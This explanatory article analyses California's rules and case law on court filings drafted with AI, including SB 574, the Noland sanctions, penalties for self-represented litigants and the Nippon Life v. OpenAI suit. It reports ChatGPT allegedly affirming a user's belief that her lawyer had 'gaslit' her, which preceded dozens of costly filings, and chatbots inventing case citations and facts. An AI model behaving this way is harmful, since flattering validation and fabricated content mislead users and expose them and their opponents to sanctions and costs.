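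The best reply is that two tiers already exist, as the Los Angeles eviction figures show, and that a cheaper service isn't always worse. In the Housing Court trial, people who got less than two hours of a lawyer's time did about as well as people who got twelve, as far as anyone could measure. But that help came from a lawyer who was in the building when the landlord made an offer. The District Court tenants had no lawyer there with them, and about two-thirds of them lost their homes.

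## What do California courts ask of people who file with AI, and who answers for the errors?

Californians without lawyers may use AI to write their court papers, and as of December 2026 no statewide rule requires them to disclose it. Whoever signs a paper is responsible for it, so the tenant with the missing deposit is responsible for her complaint even if a chatbot wrote all of it. A new state law will add considerably to lawyers' duties starting in January 2027, but it will not add any for people who represent themselves.

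### What a signature promises

Section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure requires a signature on every complaint, motion and similar paper. A lawyer signs for a client, and a person without a lawyer signs for herself. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the section with this year's amendments. Anyone who files a paper certifies four things after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

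- The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to after discovery.
- Its denials of the other side's facts have a reasonable basis.

The tenant's chatbot added a written lease that she had never mentioned. If she had no written lease and signs the filing anyway, she breaks the third promise. A judge might not expect her to research the law as a law firm would, but she needs no legal training to know whether she signed a lease.

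Under the same section, if the landlord's lawyer wants sanctions, he must first send her the motion and wait 21 days so she can correct or withdraw the paper. She gets the same 21 days if the judge raises the problem. After that, the judge can fine her or order her to pay the landlord's legal fees for the violation, but only as much as it takes to deter her and others in her position.

These promises don't fully cover invented cases. If she cites a nonexistent case for the rule that a landlord has 21 days to account for a deposit, her legal argument still rests on existing law, because the rule is in the statute. Section 128.7 doesn't explicitly require her to check that a case exists, though a judge could still disregard the brief or use other powers.

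### The new duties for lawyers

The legislature has now written such a rule for lawyers in Senate Bill 574. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and it should take effect on January 1, 2027, because it has no urgency clause.

| Duty or consequence | Lawyer, from January 2027 | Person without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Stand behind the facts and legal arguments | Yes | Yes |
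| Personally verify every citation | Yes | Not expressly |
| Tell the court about AI use | Yes, for every document | No |
| Keep private details out of open AI systems | Yes | No |
| Face a report to the State Bar | Yes | No |

Lawyers' duty to disclose AI use was a late addition to the bill. *SB 574* (2026), an official July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version that required judges to disclose any reliance on AI in their rulings, while lawyers only had to consider disclosing it in material for the public. The final law requires lawyers to tell the court about their AI use. It gives judges no new duty, and the Judicial Council only has to revisit its existing guidance for them.

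The law also forbids lawyers to "delegate the practice of law" to AI, but the meaning of that phrase is still unclear. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes it as a ban on "fully" handing over core work such as drafting briefs, but the word "fully" isn't in the law. *California SB 574* (Artificial Lawyer, 2026) cites a 1922 California decision that practicing law includes giving advice and preparing legal documents. Read strictly, the ban could cover a first draft. But the same section sets rules for lawyers who use AI "to assist", so a lawyer who reviews and corrects the draft is probably safe.

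Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574* (2026), a law firm's account of the May version, warned that making the responsible attorney personally read and check every citation could raise the cost of legal services. People who can barely afford a lawyer may pay some of that cost. If a brief has 20 citations and each takes ten minutes to check, the work would cost about $1,330 at a lawyer's rate of $400 an hour, compared with $500 at a paralegal's rate of $150. These rates are invented, but the difference would matter in a dispute over $6,000. The final text drops the word "read", which may allow a quicker check.

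Because the new disclosure duty applies only to lawyers, it probably covers AI drafting better than it covers AI errors. Lawyers probably filed most of the flagged complaints in Santa Clara, so the duty should reach a large part of the AI drafting there. If lawyers comply, researchers could also compare the disclosures with their detectors' scores. But self-represented litigants account for 59% of the American entries in Charlotin's database of hallucinations, and nothing in the new law applies to them. According to Particle News' *California and Connecticut push new AI verification rules*, a committee of Connecticut's Superior Court has proposed requiring everyone who files, with or without a lawyer, to verify citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI produced.

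The Santa Clara and San Francisco courts have little power to set their own rules for AI-drafted filings, because statewide Rule 3.20 reserves pleadings, motions and the format of papers to the Judicial Council of California and voids most local rules on those subjects. The council's AI rule, adopted in its *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) and in force since September 2025, covers policies for courts' own use of AI. It does not bind litigants, as Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State's Generative AI Use* (2025) notes.

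### What happened to the lawyer in Noland

California's leading decision on AI errors is *Noland v. Land of the Free*, from September 2025. Sylvia Noland's lawyer wrote her appeal briefs, used ChatGPT to improve them and didn't check the result. The Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025) and fined him $10,000.

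AM 1380 The Answer's *CA court hits lawyer with $10K fine for AI citations, issues warning* reports that the court called the $10,000 fine conservative and noted that the lawyer had not acted intentionally and was sorry. The judges also reported him to the State Bar, as Daily Journal's *Sanctions and bar referrals show real consequences for AI* describes, and published the opinion as a warning to others. His client, Noland, lost the appeal. According to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* (2025), the judges ordered that she receive a copy of the opinion.

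The court held the appeal frivolous but awarded the other side no legal fees, because that side's lawyers hadn't told the court about the fake citations and seem to have noticed them only when the judges did. Section 128.7 similarly requires a judge weighing sanctions to consider whether the party asking for them was diligent. The landlord's lawyer therefore has a reason to look up the tenant's citations before complaining about them.

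For a lawyer, being reported to the State Bar can matter more than the fine, because the bar can suspend a license. State law generally requires courts to report sanctions of $1,000 or more, except discovery sanctions. One State Farm lawyer was fined $999.99 over AI errors. The amount was almost certainly deliberate, and it shows that a judge can fine a lawyer without triggering the reporting requirement. A self-represented litigant has no license to lose, so a judge who wants to deter one has to use fines or sanctions that affect the case itself.

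### Penalties for people without lawyers

Courts penalize litigants as well as lawyers. A national tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray lists 194 entries with consequences for attorneys or their firms and 154 with consequences for parties.

Two appeals courts outside California reached very different outcomes. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a man in Missouri filed a brief without a lawyer in which only two of 24 case citations were genuine. He blamed an online consultant he had hired. The court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 toward his opponent's legal fees. It reasoned that people without lawyers must follow the same rules as everyone else, and that his opponent had spent money answering a brief that relied on fictitious cases.

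*Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone* (2024) was a Colorado tenant's appeal against his landlords. He admitted that he had used AI and hadn't inspected the brief, which cited several invented cases. The judges imposed no penalty because no Colorado appeals court had yet dealt with the problem, and the landlords had neither pointed out the fake cases nor asked for their fees. But the court warned that it might not be so lenient again.

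Judges usually forgive technical mistakes by people without lawyers because laypeople can't be expected to know the law. I don't think that reason extends to citing a case that doesn't exist, since checking whether a case exists takes a free search and no legal knowledge.

 

But leniency makes more sense for errors that are harder to avoid, such as misreading a real case, and the free search can miss a genuine decision. So a judge could reasonably expect the tenant to look up every case and be patient when she misreads one. For a first invented case, striking the citation and warning her may be enough. A $10,000 penalty would exceed the deposit she is suing over and deter people with good claims. A second invented case after a warning is much harder to excuse, especially if the opponent also has no lawyer and has spent evenings searching for it.

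### When a court can restrict someone's lawsuits

When a self-represented person keeps filing, a California judge can take the stronger measure of declaring them a vexatious litigant. The usual ground, listed first in San Joaquin County Superior Court's *Vexatious Litigants*, is that within seven years the person has brought at least five cases without a lawyer, outside small claims court, and either lost them or let them sit for two years without good reason. Another ground is repeatedly trying to reopen a lost case against the same defendant.

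A court can declare someone a vexatious litigant for repeatedly filing meritless papers, and this ground is the most relevant to AI because it can apply within a single lawsuit. A tenant who files everything a chatbot suggests could qualify without ever having sued before. The judge can then make her post a bond for the landlord's costs or, in extreme cases, get permission before she sues again, according to Daily Journal's *Handling Vexatious Litigants*. The test is whether the papers have merit, so the landlord doesn't have to prove that AI wrote them.

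### Can an opponent sue the chatbot's maker?

The insurer Nippon Life is trying to make OpenAI pay for a self-represented litigant's filings. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the company in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her the settlement ruled it out. She then allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, according to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. ChatGPT agreed that he had, and she fired her lawyers.

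ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that, by Nippon's count, she then filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the old case, all with ChatGPT's help. When the court refused to reopen that case, she started a new one. Nippon says it spent $300,000 responding, according to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*. With a little over 60 filings across the two cases, that is nearly $5,000 per filing. Few opponents have published any figure for such costs, and Nippon is trying to recover the money it says it spent.

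Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed a complaint against OpenAI in a Chicago federal court in March, accusing it of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the courts and practicing law without a license. The interference claim requires that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally induced her to break it. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT predicts words and can't have the necessary knowledge or intent. Nippon answers that OpenAI showed its own intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI monitors chats.

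Kalish accuses OpenAI of taking inconsistent positions, because it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that advances access to justice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a law library also helps people sue without intending anything. Separately, Nippon must show that ChatGPT changed what Dela Torre did, because she wanted to reopen the case before she asked it. Nippon may be able to show this, since her lawyer's refusal could well have ended the matter if she had had to write the motions alone.

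The license claim depends on a statute that Illinois wrote for unlicensed individuals. Kalish thinks a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services is the obvious fit, but Nippon didn't use it. He writes that a friend who had done the same work for Dela Torre would clearly have broken the law. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, OpenAI says that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that it was up to the judge in her case to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit in May, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The case was still pending in October.

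If Nippon wins, AI companies may stop answering legal questions to avoid similar suits. That would most benefit insurers, landlords and other frequent defendants, and most hurt people like the tenant. But a sweeping win for OpenAI could make it harder for users to recover losses from bad advice. A court could treat the two situations differently, since a user who relied on the advice has a more natural complaint about it than her opponent does.

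An Illinois ruling wouldn't bind California courts. California's old definition of practicing law also seems broad enough to describe what chatbots do. The state's chatbot bills this year covered other subjects, such as customer service, toys and companion chatbots for minors, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

New York lawmakers have considered a bill on this question. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, says people should be able to seek damages when a chatbot claims to be a lawyer or another licensed professional. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill covers far more than impersonation and doesn't make clear where information ends and legal practice begins. A ban on posing as a lawyer would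 not take any help away from the tenant, but if companies responded to a vague law by blocking all legal answers, she would have to go back to the library for help.

### Could the landlord read her chats?

The tenant may admit things to a chatbot that she wouldn't tell the landlord, such as leaving a hole in the wall. If she told a lawyer instead, the conversation would normally be privileged, so the landlord couldn't demand to see it. A chatbot isn't a lawyer, and two federal rulings from February 2026 differed on whether chatbot conversations are protected.

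In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York judge ruled that prosecutors could use documents a fraud defendant had made with Claude while preparing his defense. The judge reasoned that Claude was not his attorney, its terms of use gave him little reason to expect confidentiality, and his lawyers hadn't told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan judge refused to make a woman representing herself in an employment case hand over her ChatGPT material. He treated it as work product, the notes and drafts a side prepares for a lawsuit, and held that typing them into a software tool wasn't the same as showing them to her opponent.

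The tenant's position is closer to Warner's. Privilege protects conversations with a lawyer, and she doesn't have one. But work-product protection can cover a person's own preparation, and a California appeals court held in 1999 that people without lawyers can claim it. Neither 2026 ruling binds a judge in San Jose, however, and the protection may not cover a chat from before she was considering a lawsuit. Dela Torre took a further risk by uploading her lawyer's letters, because sharing privileged letters with an outside company can end the privilege.

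Whatever a court rules, people outside the case may also be able to see a chat. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Under the new California law, lawyers must keep client secrets out of open systems, but nobody has to warn the tenant to do the same with hers.

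### Would disclosure or automatic checks help?

Extending the disclosure duty to everyone would be easy, but judges would learn little from it. If 72% of self-represented complaints in a county show signs of AI, most of those litigants would have to check a box marked "I used AI." A judge couldn't tell from the box whether a tenant had a chatbot fix her grammar or signed a draft she hadn't read. The disclosure could also bias a judge who dislikes AI against the person filing.

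A rule requiring filers to disclose AI use also raises a question of fairness. California lets a lawyer draft papers for a self-represented person in a civil case without disclosing that help in the document, so the rule would require more of someone who used a free chatbot than of someone who could pay a ghostwriter. A statement that the filer has looked up every citation would be more useful, because it would prompt the filer to do so.

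The court could also check the citations itself when a brief arrives. This would help opponents and judges, and it would help the tenant most if she learned about an invented case before anyone else read her brief. But the court shouldn't reject briefs automatically. Suppose litigants file 1,000 briefs with five case citations each, and 100 of the 5,000 citations are fake. If the checker caught 80 of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of the real citations, it would raise 49 false alarms, and automatic rejection could make up to 49 people miss a deadline over a genuine case. They would lose very little if the court instead sent a warning and gave them a few days to respond. These checks would do little for complaints, which seldom cite cases.

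### Forms, official tools and AI for judges

Better forms would do more to improve complaints. California's contract form already includes the statement that the plaintiff met her own obligations, which the tenant's chatbot left out. A form for deposit disputes could also have the tenant state whether she wants the bad-faith penalty and which facts support it. People who distrust AI or have no computer could use it, and the landlord would get a complaint that is easy to answer. But the state can write forms only for common disputes, so someone with an unusual one would still need a chatbot or a lawyer.

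Official AI tools could offer more help, but a court chatbot would have to stay as neutral as the self-help staff, so it couldn't tell the tenant whether to claim the penalty. A legal aid group could run the tool instead, though it might then exclude people who earn too much for legal aid. Someone would also have to decide who bears the loss when an official tool gives the wrong deadline. Unless the court agrees to excuse the resulting late filing, the user would face the same risk as with ChatGPT but have more reason to trust the answer.

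Courts are also giving AI to judges. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the Los Angeles court is testing an AI clerk from a company called Learned Hand that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and at least nine other states have similar pilots. Faster rulings would help everyone waiting for one, but an AI summary could leave out important facts. That risk is greater for people without lawyers, whose best facts are often buried in a badly organized story. If a summary omits the tenant's ten unanswered calls, the judge may never see her evidence of bad faith.

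Under California's rules, judges and court staff are to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct its errors. *Part 2 · Administration of the Judicial Branch* also requires disclosure for some AI-generated work that courts give the public. But under the statewide standard for judges' decisions, a judge need only consider disclosing AI use, so a litigant might never know about it.

She would have little recourse against the judge in any case. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* describes a Nevada suit that accused a state judge of delegating her ruling to AI. A federal court held that judicial immunity barred the suit. The normal remedy for a judge's error is an appeal, which requires another brief with more legal argument and more citations to check. Most people in the tenant's position would write that brief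 with a chatbot too.
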